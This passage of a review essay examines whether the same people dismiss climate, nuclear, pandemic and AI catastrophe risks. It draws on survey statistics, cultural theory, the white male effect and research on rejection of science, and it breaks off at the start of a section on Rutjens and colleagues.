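# Do the Same People Dismiss Climate, Nuclear, Pandemic and AI Risks?

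## What it means for risk dismissal to cluster

Specialists warn that climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause catastrophe, and some say human extinction. For each risk, part of the public thinks the warnings are overblown, an attitude psychologists and political scientists usually call "skepticism". They have studied it most closely for climate change and most often in the United States. Only a few have asked whether people who dismiss one of these risks also dismiss the others.

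Whether the same people dismiss every risk matters for building political support for rules on AI. If one block of people dismisses every catastrophe, a coalition for such rules faces a fixed opposition, which it may outvote but can hardly win over. If different people dismiss different risks, the coalition can look for allies anywhere, including among voters who reject climate policy. The answer also affects which arguments will work, because comparing AI to pandemics helps only with people who take pandemics seriously. AI scientists and company heads made that comparison in a 2023 statement that put extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) quote in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* as a prominent expression of the fear of extinction from AI.

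Dismissing a risk means judging it to be no threat, negligible or not worth acting on. Dismissal clusters when the same people dismiss two or more risks more often than would be expected by chance.

### The meanings of dismissal

A person who calls a warning overblown may deny that the hazard exists, or may accept that it exists but think it very unlikely to strike. Others think a disaster is quite possible but accept the risk for its benefits, for example because they believe nuclear weapons keep the peace. Jenkins, Lachlan and Osman (2024), in *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, call this trade-off between risks and benefits "risk tolerance" and argue that researchers need to study it along with risk perception.

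Some people distrust those who warn about AI risk. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that the signatories of the 2023 statement included academics, politicians and civil-society figures who do not share the companies' interests. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, one speaker attributes the whole discussion to status anxiety among prominent men in science.

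Disliking a remedy can also make people doubt the problem. Campbell and Kay (2014) ran four studies on this in *Solution Aversion*. Three traced part of Republicans' doubt about environmental science to a conflict between their values and the most commonly discussed remedies. The fourth, on crime, found the same tendency among people with liberal views on gun control. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

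*What is climate change scepticism?* (Capstick and Pidgeon, 2013) drew on discussion groups with 47 people in Bristol and a survey that put twenty doubtful or fatalistic statements about climate change to 500 people across the United Kingdom. The statements formed two main groups, within which people's answers tended to rise and fall together. Epistemic scepticism is doubt about the evidence and the scientists. Response scepticism is doubt that action will achieve anything, mixed with boredom at the subject. Both were about equally linked to calling oneself a sceptic (correlations of 0.60 and 0.58, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Concern about climate change was lower among people with more of either kind of scepticism, but the link was stronger for response scepticism (−0.40) than for epistemic scepticism (−0.25). A survey that asks only whether people believe the science will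 therefore miss many who have dismissed the risk for practical purposes.

AI adds a complication because people dismiss its dangers for opposite reasons. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American public talk about AI by whether it treats the technology as good or bad, effective or ineffective, and advancing quickly or slowly. In the narrative Morris calls Denial, AI is harmful but does not work and will improve slowly, so there is no reason to fear a superintelligence. In Hype, AI is powerful, fast-moving and good. In Normalcy, a milder view than either, AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and calls for no drastic steps. The same news can push these groups in opposite directions. Morris cites new solutions to old mathematical problems as evidence against Denial, while a believer in Hype can take them as a reason for more confidence.

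Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find a similar division in manifestos on AI among people who fear extinction, accelerationists who want to unleash the technology, and critical scholars who care most about present harms. The split matters for politics. A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, notes that the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued on the same side of a public debate, against people who fear AI catastrophe. The post predicts that the two would disagree about whether governments are more likely to regulate AI too much or too little, with Mitchell closer to the people who fear extinction. A pollster who counts people like Mitchell and people like LeCun together as "AI skeptics" could find no overall link with climate dismissal even if each group had a strong one, because the two links might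 run in opposite directions and cancel.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose that a share P(A) of the public dismisses risk A and a share P(B) dismisses risk B. If the two attitudes had nothing to do with each other, the share dismissing both would be the product, or chance overlap:

chance overlap = P(A) × P(B)

Researchers can compare this with the overlap they observe, P(A and B), by dividing one by the other:

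ratio = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

A ratio of 1 means no link, and anything above 1 means clustering. The correlation between two yes/no answers, which statisticians write as φ (phi), starts from the difference instead and scales it by how much each answer varies:

φ = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

Take an invented survey of 1,000 people in which 20% dismiss A, 20% dismiss B and 10% dismiss both.

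| | Dismiss B | Take B seriously | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss A | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Take A seriously | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If dismissing A and dismissing B were unrelated, 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of people would dismiss both. In this example, 10% do, so the ratio is 10 / 4 = 2.5 and the correlation is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375. Half of those who dismiss A also dismiss B, compared with one in eight of everyone else. That is strong clustering by the standards of opinion research, but 100 of the 200 people who dismiss A still take B seriously.

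The ratio and φ can each mislead when used alone. Medical researchers use both to study which diseases strike the same patients, and *Network-based analysis of comorbidities risk during an infection* warns that the ratio exaggerates links between rare conditions and that φ understates links between a rare condition and a common one. The same problems arise with opinions. If 1% of people dismiss A, 1% dismiss B and 0.1% dismiss both, the ratio is 10, but φ is only 0.09 and nine in ten of those who dismiss A do not dismiss B. If 5% dismiss A, 40% dismiss B and everyone who dismisses A also dismisses B, φ is still only 0.28.

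With several risks, researchers can ask whether a common factor lies behind the answers, meaning a single underlying tendency that would explain why they move together. Each answer then has a loading, a number for how strongly it reflects the tendency, and the correlation between any two answers should equal the product of their loadings. In the invented survey, loadings of about 0.61 on each risk would do it, since 0.61 × 0.61 is roughly 0.375. But so would many other pairs of numbers, which is why two risks can never test the idea. Four risks can. One common factor requires that

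r(AB) × r(CD) = r(AC) × r(BD) = r(AD) × r(BC)

where r(AB) is the correlation between the answers on A and B, because each product multiplies the same four loadings. If climate went closely with pandemics, and nuclear war with AI, but the other pairs hardly moved together, the products would differ and two tendencies would fit better than one.

A common factor summarises correlations but does not identify their cause. It also does not always appear where one might expect it. Hoes and Gilardi analysed answers about AI alone and found that worry about extinction and worry about immediate harms, such as bias and job losses, were separate factors.

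### Why the same people might dismiss several risks

Ideology is the most familiar explanation. The remedies for climate change and pandemics usually involve government action, and *How to distinguish climate sceptics, antivaxxers, and persistent sceptics* (Clulow and Reiner, 2024) reviews studies in which conservatives' aversion to such action contributes to doubt about both risks. Elite cues, the signals from party leaders and media that tell supporters which position their side holds, can produce the same result without any reasoning about remedies. If either explanation is right, dismissal should follow party, and most of the clustering should disappear among people in the same party. If cues are responsible, supporters should also change their views when their leaders do, and a risk on which leaders are silent or split should not cluster with the others. The pattern may differ in countries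 whose parties divide differently on these issues.

Institutional trust is the belief that scientists, government, media or companies tell the truth and act competently. Few people can check a climate model or a vaccine trial, so trust in experts serves as a shortcut, as Clulow and Reiner note. If distrust drives dismissal, people should tend to dismiss risks together when the same institutions warn about them, regardless of respondents' party. The prediction is less clear for AI because company heads are among those giving the warning, so distrust of companies could lead a person either to fear AI or to doubt the warnings.

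Worldview, a person's general preference about how society should be ordered, is more basic than party. Researchers usually measure it on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. Capstick and Pidgeon found that individualism, measured by statements about solving one's own problems and being free to make money, strongly predicted both epistemic and response scepticism about climate change. If worldview explains dismissal, people who share a worldview should dismiss the same set of risks. An individualist may dismiss hazards whose remedies restrict markets but be alarmed by a hazard that governments create. Few people would dismiss every risk, and which ones they dismissed would depend on what each risk seems to threaten.

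The least political explanation for the clustering is a general tendency to worry. *Factors influencing risk perception during Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEIC)*, a review of earlier studies, reports that people who score higher on anxiety and worry tend to see a higher risk of infection. PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a US study in which more neurotic and lonelier people viewed AI's large-scale impact more negatively. If temperament were the cause, people who dismissed one of the four risks would tend to dismiss the others, along with dangers that no party has taken up, and the dismissers would be calm people. But worry may not be that general. In *What’s the Risk?*, high worriers gave higher estimates than low worriers of their chance of meeting everyday fear triggers, but the two groups gave similar estimates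 for spiders and snakes.

### The finite pool of worry

All these explanations allow concern about one risk to go with concern about another. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis instead holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) write in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* that scholars first used the idea to explain rises and falls in environmental concern, and that earlier work had found climate concern giving way to economic worry after the 2008 recession. The opposite hypothesis, called affect generalization in *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, is that worry in one domain spills over into others.

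Evensen and colleagues tested the finite pool of worry hypothesis by surveying the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People did tweet less about climate change, with the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" falling by more than half.

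Whether risk dismissal clusters depends more on how people rank in their concern than on the average level of concern. A new threat can lower everyone's concern about an old one while the most concerned people stay the most concerned about both. *Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) reports an American survey from April 2020 that randomly gave people questions about either the coronavirus or climate change, then asked 800 of them which of six research policies they would support. Those who had just answered questions about climate change backed an average of 1.00 of the three climate policies, compared with 0.61 among those who had just answered questions about the coronavirus. This looks like concern about the coronavirus crowding out concern about climate change, though respondents may simply have been thinking of limited budgets. Yet people who backed more pandemic policies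 also tended to back more climate policies (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for political orientation).

Critics who say that AI extinction warnings distract from present harms rely on a version of the same hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe and did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, participants seemed to rate the impact of those harms lower, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a larger sample. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence on the hypothesis mixed and cites work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

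### What can mislead

Response style, a habit of answering high, low or "agree" to every item, can look exactly like clustering. Suppose that 5% of respondents tick "no threat" for everything to get through the questionnaire, and that the rest dismiss risks A and B independently, at rates that bring the total dismissing each risk to 20%. Then 7.4% of respondents dismiss both and the correlation is 0.21, even though the attitudes are unrelated. Researchers guard against this by wording some statements in the opposite direction. Only one of Capstick and Pidgeon's twenty statements, that the effects of climate change are likely to be catastrophic, ran against the sceptical direction. It grouped with gloomy statements about human selfishness rather than with either main group. Either a habit of agreeing or pessimism would produce that result.

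Wording can change who counts as a dismisser. Clulow and Reiner, who surveyed eight countries, counted as climate sceptics only those who said that climate change was "not a threat" to their country. Counting everyone who did not call it a major threat would have included 35% of respondents. Their second measure was refusal of a COVID-19 vaccine, so the overlap they report is between doubting a hazard and rejecting a remedy. For AI, the choice of harm matters a great deal. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tests with 1,063 respondents showed that messages about jobs and children mobilised people most and that messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The word "risk" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that people in nine countries who saw more risk in AI gave more support to its military use, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.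 One explanation they offer is that some people worry about AI because they think it is powerful. If so, a low risk score may reflect a belief that AI is weak, and people who give high scores may still want the military to use it.

Some survey designs cannot detect clustering. In the survey by Bostrom and colleagues, each person rated the threat of either climate change or the coronavirus, but not both. Americans rated the two threats very similarly on average, but those averages don't show whether the same people would have rated both high. Only the policy question, which covered both subjects, allowed a comparison of each person's answers on the two.

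Party averages mislead more often, because polls report them so readily. In a public split evenly between two parties, suppose 30% of one party dismiss risk A and 30% dismiss risk B, while in the other party 10% dismiss each. The partisan gap is 20 percentage points on both questions, and a newspaper would conclude that the same voters reject both warnings. But if the two attitudes are unrelated within each party, only 5% of the public dismiss both risks, compared with the 4% expected by chance, and the correlation between the attitudes is 0.06.

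Party in this example is a shared predictor, a trait that goes with dismissal of both risks in the same direction. Its correlation with each attitude is 0.25. When a shared predictor is the only link between two attitudes, the correlation between them is the product of its correlations with each, which here is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. A moderate predictor therefore produces very weak clustering by itself. Clulow and Reiner found that distrust of scientists predicted both climate scepticism and vaccine refusal, yet only 1.4% of their respondents held both positions in the strictest form. That share exceeds chance, but most of the people who rejected one warning did not reject the other.

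## Worldviews and the perceived risks of nuclear power and pollution

In the 1970s psychologists began to ask why people fear nuclear power more than cars, which kill and injure far more people each year. The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to infer how much risk people accept in return for a benefit. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally considered current risks unacceptably high, and their ratings showed little systematic relationship between risk and benefit.

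Psychologists call this line of research the psychometric approach. Participants also rated each hazard on scales such as whether people expose themselves to it voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. Participants thought X-rays, which also involve radiation, were more familiar and less dreadful. By 1987, when Slovic summarised the work in the journal *Science*, researchers had reduced these scales to two main dimensions. "Dread" combines lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. "Unknown" describes hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to do harm. People rated a hazard as riskier the more dread it aroused.

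The fit was very close because researchers averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before comparing the hazards, and averaging removes the differences between people. For example, two towns might each have two residents who rate three hazards from 0 to 100.

| | Nuclear power | Pesticides | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, Ann | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Town 1, Ben | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Town 2, Cat | 90 | 30 | 30 |
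| Town 2, Dev | 50 | 70 | 30 |

The averages in both towns are 70, 50 and 30. But Ben is calmer than Ann about everything, while Dev is calmer than Cat about nuclear power and more worried about pesticides. Averages can help explain why the public fears nuclear power more than X-rays, but not whether the people who dismiss one hazard also dismiss the others.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made this objection in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996). When applied to individual answers, the psychometric approach explained only about 20% of the variance in people's ratings. Sjöberg called the stronger claims a "statistical illusion". People also attribute different characteristics to the same risk, according to work by Claire Marris and colleagues cited in the review *Cultural Theory and Risk*.

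### Cultural theory

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why people fear different risks. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, presents their theory as a map of worldviews with two axes. "Group" is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" is how far sex, rank, age and similar classifications determine who may do what. People tend to believe in dangers that discredit behaviour they already dislike and to doubt dangers that discredit behaviour they value.

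In Douglas and Wildavsky's theory, each way of life has "its own typical risk portfolio". Individualists resist restrictions on markets, so they should dismiss warnings about pollution and technology. Hierarchists should dismiss them too, because the warnings imply that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians, who blame industry for inequality, should readily believe them.

Wildavsky and Karl Dake, a doctoral student, published the first statistical test of the theory in 1990, using two surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents. Dake built separate scales for egalitarianism, individualism and hierarchy from questions already in the surveys. Respondents scored as egalitarian if they wanted a "fairness revolution", as individualist if they thought private profit was the main motive for hard work, and as hierarchist if they supported greater military preparedness. The scales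 correlated with what people worried about, but Dake reported only the statistically significant correlations. Later researchers often found that answers to the questions within a scale were only weakly correlated with each other. Some people also scored high on scales that were supposed to be mutually exclusive, so the theory made no clear prediction about them.

Kahan's team replaced these scales with two continuous ones, each running between opposite poles. Agreeing that "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" moves a person towards hierarchy, and agreeing that the government interferes too much in everyday life moves them towards individualism. The combinations yield four types, of which Kahan expects hierarchical individualists to be the most dismissive of environmental risks. Many cultural theorists assign this combination to fatalists, who think precautions are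 futile. Kahan instead assigns it to the "Marlboro Man", a rancher who resents outside interference but rules a strictly ordered household. The rancher would probably dismiss global warming but worry a great deal about social deviance.

In American samples, people who score high on one scale tend to score high on the other, although the two are meant to measure different things. The correlation was about 0.3 in Kahan's early samples and about 0.4 in later ones, with one above 0.5. Another American study found 0.74, and an Australian one only 0.22. If the scales were unrelated, a quarter of people would score above the median on both. With normally distributed scores, that share rises to about 30% at a correlation of 0.3 and 38% at 0.74. At the highest correlation, the two scales measure nearly the same thing, and worldview becomes hard to tell apart from left-right ideology. Kahan's research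 group, the Cultural Cognition Project, maintains that the scales still explain more of the variance in views on climate change than ideology or party does.

### Protecting group identity

Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold certain beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Critics objected that this treats a way of life as if it had purposes of its own. Kahan instead looks for the cause in individuals. People gain status, friends and self-respect from their groups, and holding a belief that their group rejects puts these at risk. They therefore fit their beliefs to the group's without noticing, a process Kahan calls identity-protective cognition.

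One experiment asked people about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, because about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Among participants who received no information, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read a balanced account of the benefits and risks, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so. If AI followed the same path, views would divide by worldview as people learned about it.

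In another experiment, participants read a newspaper article about a scientific report on global warming. The findings were the same in every copy, but the scientists recommended stronger pollution controls in one version and more nuclear power in the other. Individualists and hierarchists were more likely to believe the findings when the scientists recommended nuclear power. However, those in a control group, who read about a traffic signal instead, were less sceptical about climate change than readers of either version. The nuclear version therefore seems to have made individualists and hierarchists more sceptical, though less so than the pollution-control version did.

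Identity can also make hierarchical individualists the more worried group. In a study of 1,500 Americans, they saw more danger than egalitarian communitarians in the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Kahan attributes this to hierarchists associating the vaccine with premarital sex and individualists disliking state health programmes. His team also found that worldview predicted beliefs about whether abortion damages women's health and whether gun control leaves people defenceless against criminals, dangers that people with hierarchical views might be expected to stress. Someone who dismisses the risks of pollution may therefore rate other dangers higher than the average citizen does.

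### The white male effect

Other researchers identified a similar group of people in a different way. For *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz interviewed 1,512 American adults by telephone in the winter of 1992–93. Respondents rated the health risk from 25 hazards, including nuclear power plants, climate change, cigarettes and suntanning, on a four-point scale from "almost no health risk" to "high health risk". White men gave lower average ratings than white women on every hazard. Among non-white respondents, men and women differed significantly on only one, stress. A biological difference between the sexes should have appeared in both groups, so the researchers looked for a social explanation.

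To find out which white men caused the gap, the researchers removed white men one at a time, starting with the lowest average rating, until the rest had the same average as everyone else. This removed 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%. Later papers give a lower share, such as the 30% reported by Finucane, Slovic and colleagues in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000). Both percentages are the share of white men needed to account for the gap, not the share who dismissed every hazard. Another 124 respondents who were not white men, 101 of them white women, had scores in the same low range.

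The 246 men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, who included the remaining white men. They also had more trust in the people who manage risks.

| View | The 246 white men | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Government and industry can be trusted to manage technological risks properly | 48% | 31% |
| We can trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |
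| Local residents should not have the authority to close a nuclear plant they think is badly run | 50% | 25% |
| Society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent | 32% | 21% |
| We have gone too far in pushing equal rights | 43% | 31% |

This differs from Clulow and Reiner's finding that people who distrust scientists are more likely to dismiss climate change. The two results are compatible if the effect of trust depends on whether the trusted institution treats the risk as serious. Confidence in the engineers who run nuclear plants makes nuclear power seem safe, while confidence in climate scientists makes global warming seem dangerous. Institutional trust can therefore lead the same person to dismiss one risk and take another seriously.

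In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005) tested whether worldview could explain the white male effect. They surveyed 1,844 American adults by telephone in 2004, with extra African-American respondents, and combined questions about nuclear power, global warming and pollution into one scale. Nearly half of white men (49%) were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women and 8% of black men. Once the analysis included worldview, race no longer predicted concern. The gap between men and women disappeared when the researchers also accounted for the particularly low concern of hierarchical white men.

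Kahan and colleagues argue that white male hierarchical individualists dismiss environmental risks because they earn respect through positions of authority in industry and government, and environmental warnings implicitly blame the people in those positions. Women with the same outlook earn respect mainly at home, so the warnings threaten their status less. The 2005 draft called this motive "cultural status anxiety", and the published version, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), called it identity protection. The Cultural Cognition Project has since estimated that white male hierarchical individualists make up less than a sixth of the population, and reported from a 2013 survey that they do not dismiss every risk.

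Even these men were far from denying all danger. They averaged 2.61 on the four-point environmental scale, slightly above its middle, compared with 3.23 for egalitarian, communitarian white men. In the 1992–93 survey, 56% of all white men rated cigarettes a high risk and 49% rated nuclear waste one. Kahan's phrase "extreme skepticism" means low concern compared with other Americans.

Worldview may not fully explain why perceived risk differs by race and sex. A survey in Louisiana's heavily polluted "Cancer Alley", reported in *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, also traced much of the difference to white men who were more accepting of risk. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) studied whether women and minorities see more danger because they feel more vulnerable. Kahan and colleagues report that these feelings mattered, but that race and sex still predicted concern after the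 analysis controlled for them.

### General risk sensitivity

Sjöberg thinks worldviews explain too little of perceived risk to matter much. In a set of mainly European studies, Dake's worldview scales accounted for only about 5% of the variance in people's risk ratings. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris found at most 6% in a representative French sample of 1,022 people. Sjöberg calculated that correcting for unreliable scales, which some researchers blamed for the weak results, would raise the 5% only to 7%.

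Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, tested whether the scales worked better in the United States, where they were developed, by giving the original questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. The pattern of correlations closely matched Dake's, but the scales explained on average only 9.3% of the variance in respondents' concern about 36 social problems and 3.4% of the variance in their ratings of 51 risks. This was a weak test of the theory's explanatory power, because about 60% of the respondents called themselves liberal and almost two-thirds were women, and correlations tend to shrink when people in a sample resemble one another.

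Sjöberg's alternative explanation is general risk sensitivity. As Sjöberg put it in Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, "Some people are worried about virtually all risks, others about almost none." The Fresno study measured sensitivity as a person's average rating of all the risks except the one under study. Together with trust and general dissatisfaction, this average explained about 48% of the variance in risk ratings. Adding Dake's scales raised that figure by less than one percentage point.

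In those results, the average of many ratings explains 48% of the variance in one more rating, which implies a correlation of a little under 0.5 between two typical ratings. Kahan's data give a similar figure. The published reliability of the three-question environmental scale (0.72) implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between the answers on nuclear power, global warming and pollution. By this evidence, Americans who worry less about one technological or environmental hazard tend to worry less about the others.

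But sensitivity, like any common factor, does not explain why the ratings are correlated, and it is calculated from the same ratings it is used to predict. The measure also reflects how people use rating scales, as Sjöberg partly acknowledged by attributing the result to "scale use" as well as sensitivity. Kahan's questions have a similar weakness because they asked respondents how strongly they agreed that each risk was serious.

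Kahan replies that critics such as Sjöberg measured worldviews with poor survey questions. A question about "welfare cheats" may reveal an American's worldview but mean little to a Swede, so he argues that each country needs its own questions and that the failure of translated ones in Europe does not refute the theory. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World*, which uses a poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, offers the theory some support outside the United States. People in more individualistic countries perceived lower risks in daily life, even after the analysis controlled for their experience of those risks. However, a difference between countries may not hold between individuals within a country.

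*Prediction vs. Inference* (2013) quotes a post in which Kahan reports a much larger effect, with worldviews accounting for 45% of the variance in one data set. In the 2004 telephone survey, adding the two worldview scales to party, ideology and demographic traits raised the explained variance only from 21% to 27%. Part of the difference probably comes from overlap. Adding the scales shrank the link between conservatism and low concern to about a third of its size, so the scales and ideology were largely measuring the same thing.

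The more strongly worldviews affect attitudes, the more clustering they can produce. A worldview that explains 6% of the variance in each of two attitudes would by itself produce a correlation of only 0.06 between them, while one that explains 45% would produce a correlation of 0.45. If Sjöberg's estimates are right, the ratings in these surveys are much more closely correlated than worldview alone could explain, so something else must contribute, whether temperament, a habit of answering or another shared belief.

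Kahan's team also found people who seemed fearless. Participants in the nanotechnology study who said they already knew a lot about the subject rated the risks of nuclear power, genetically modified food, mad cow disease, private guns and the internet as low. Kahan suspected that a third factor explained both their knowledge and their low ratings, and found that hierarchical individualists were the most likely to claim such knowledge. Sjöberg could equally describe these people as insensitive to risk.

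### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Most of this research concerns nuclear power, so its results are not evidence about nuclear war. Neither the 25 hazards in the 1992–93 survey nor Kahan's environmental scale included nuclear weapons. The psychometric studies did include them, and Slovic placed both weapons and power plants among the most dreaded hazards, but that finding is based on average ratings.

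Nuclear power and nuclear weapons may worry different people. Nuclear power is a commercial technology that individualists can defend against regulation, while nuclear weapons belong to the state. Hierarchists may value weapons as a defence against foreign enemies, and Dake used support for military preparedness to help identify them. Sjöberg's questionnaire asked the same people about both subjects. The table shows how strongly each of Dake's scales correlated with concern about six problems.

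| Concern | Egalitarianism | Individualism | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of nuclear energy | 0.29 | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Environmental pollution | 0.29 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| Nuclear war and annihilation | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Foreign attack on the United States | −0.15 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Lack of law and order | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Civil disobedience | −0.18 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Individualists and hierarchists worried somewhat less than others about nuclear energy and pollution, and more about foreign attack and disorder, as cultural theory predicts. Their concern about nuclear war was about the same as everyone else's. In a sample of 141, correlations weaker than about 0.17 could easily arise by chance, so the contrast between nuclear energy and nuclear war is suggestive at best. The difference between women and men may carry over from nuclear power to nuclear weapons more readily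 than the differences between worldviews do, since Flynn and colleagues note that many earlier studies had found women more worried than men about both.

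## Rejection of climate science, vaccines and genetically modified food

Researchers studying worldviews asked people how dangerous they thought various hazards were. A separate line of research examines whether people accept scientists' conclusions, and some of its surveys ask the same people about several topics. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer, 2013) compared Americans' views on climate change, childhood vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food.

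In June 2012 the survey firm Qualtrics recruited US residents from an online panel of more than 5.5 million people. The firm used propensity weighting, a method for making a sample of volunteers resemble the general population. Of the 1,383 people who opened the survey, 1,001 answered every question and passed an attention check.

Respondents rated five statements on each topic from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About 38% disagreed that genetic modification of food is safe and reliable, 21% disagreed that human CO2 emissions cause climate change, and 7% disagreed that vaccines are a safe and reliable way to prevent disease. Three more scales measured possible causes of these opinions. Seven statements about parties, socialism and the media measured conservatism, and five about the merits of unregulated markets measured free-market belief. The conspiracy scale covered six theories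 unrelated to the three topics, such as the claim that film-makers staged the Moon landings. The researchers left out the theory that climate change is a hoax by corrupt scientists, which 200 of the 1,001 respondents believed, because believing it is already a way of rejecting climate science.

Lewandowsky and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model. This technique estimates the attitude behind each set of answers, allowing for random error, and then how strongly each predictor goes with acceptance of the science when the other predictors stay the same. A weight of −0.42 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor are 0.42 standard deviations lower in acceptance. Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2015), in *Correction*, fixed an error in the conservatism scale and published these weights:

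| Predictor | Climate science | Vaccines | GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market belief | −0.42 | −0.32 | none |
| Conservatism | −0.39 | +0.23 | none |
| Conspiracist thinking | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.13 |

The correction also disclosed that the data included some teenagers and two impossible ages, 5 and 32,757. Removing the impossible ages and controlling for age and sex changed no weight by more than 0.02.

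Conservatism and free-market belief both strongly predicted rejection of climate science, but on vaccines, free-market belief predicted rejection and conservatism predicted acceptance. Someone one standard deviation above average on both would be about 0.8 standard deviations below average in accepting climate science, but only 0.09 below in accepting vaccines. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that libertarians object to compulsory vaccination while some people on the left distrust drug companies. The evidence about the left is weak, because conservatism on its own had no significant link with views on vaccines.

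Neither belief predicted views on GM food, although journalists had often attributed opposition to the left. On the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, the researchers counted this among their most surprising results. They argued that conservatives resist scientific findings that threaten the existing economic order, and that research on GM food, unlike climate science, poses no such threat.

### How far the three attitudes overlap

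Conspiracist thinking was the only predictor associated in the same direction with attitudes on all three topics, so it is the best candidate for a general tendency to reject science. But the three attitudes hardly formed a cluster. Acceptance of vaccines and acceptance of GM food correlated at 0.39. Acceptance of climate science correlated at only 0.13 with acceptance of vaccines and at −0.08, not reliably different from zero, with acceptance of GM food. A single common factor does not fit these correlations well. Because no loading can exceed 1, the other two correlations would require the one between climate science and GM food to be at least 0.39 × 0.13, or 0.05.

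Conspiracist thinking also explains little of the overlap between rejecting vaccines and rejecting GM food. It correlated at −0.52 with acceptance of vaccines and −0.13 with acceptance of GM food. If it were the only link between the two attitudes, they would correlate at 0.07 instead of 0.39.

Some of the link between conspiracist thinking and rejection of vaccines may come from a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Agreeing with any of the six conspiracy statements raised a respondent's conspiracy score, while each science scale mixed three favourable statements with two unfavourable ones. A respondent who ticked "agree" every time would score 4 on the conspiracy scale, far above the average of 2.37, and 3.2 on every science scale. That is below the average for vaccines (3.70), about average for climate (3.24) and above average for GM food (2.84). Habitual agreement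 would exaggerate the link for vaccines and hide part of any link for GM food.

Critics have concentrated on the climate result. Dixon and Jones (2015), in *Conspiracist ideation as a predictor of climate-science rejection*, argued that the model assumed a straight-line relationship that the data did not show. Lewandowsky replied in *The robust relationship between conspiracist cognition and rejection of (climate) science*, published on Shaping Tomorrow's World. The two sides disagreed over 35 respondents who had answered "neutral" to every statement on both subjects. Removing them made the simple correlation non-significant but did not affect the full model's result, and Lewandowsky objected to dropping people after seeing the data. The attention check had told respondents to select "Neutral", so it could not catch anyone who ticked that box throughout. Both sides agree that the link is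 small, and Lewandowsky puts it at about 4% of the variance in views on climate science.

### Different causes for different topics

If rejecting science were a single trait, the same characteristics should predict it on every topic. Rutjens, Sutton and van der Lee (2018) tested this in *Not all skepticism is equal*, using American data and measures of religion, morality and scientific knowledge that earlier research had mostly left out. They ran three online studies with 105 to 173 participants each and analysed an existing national survey of 1,430 people.

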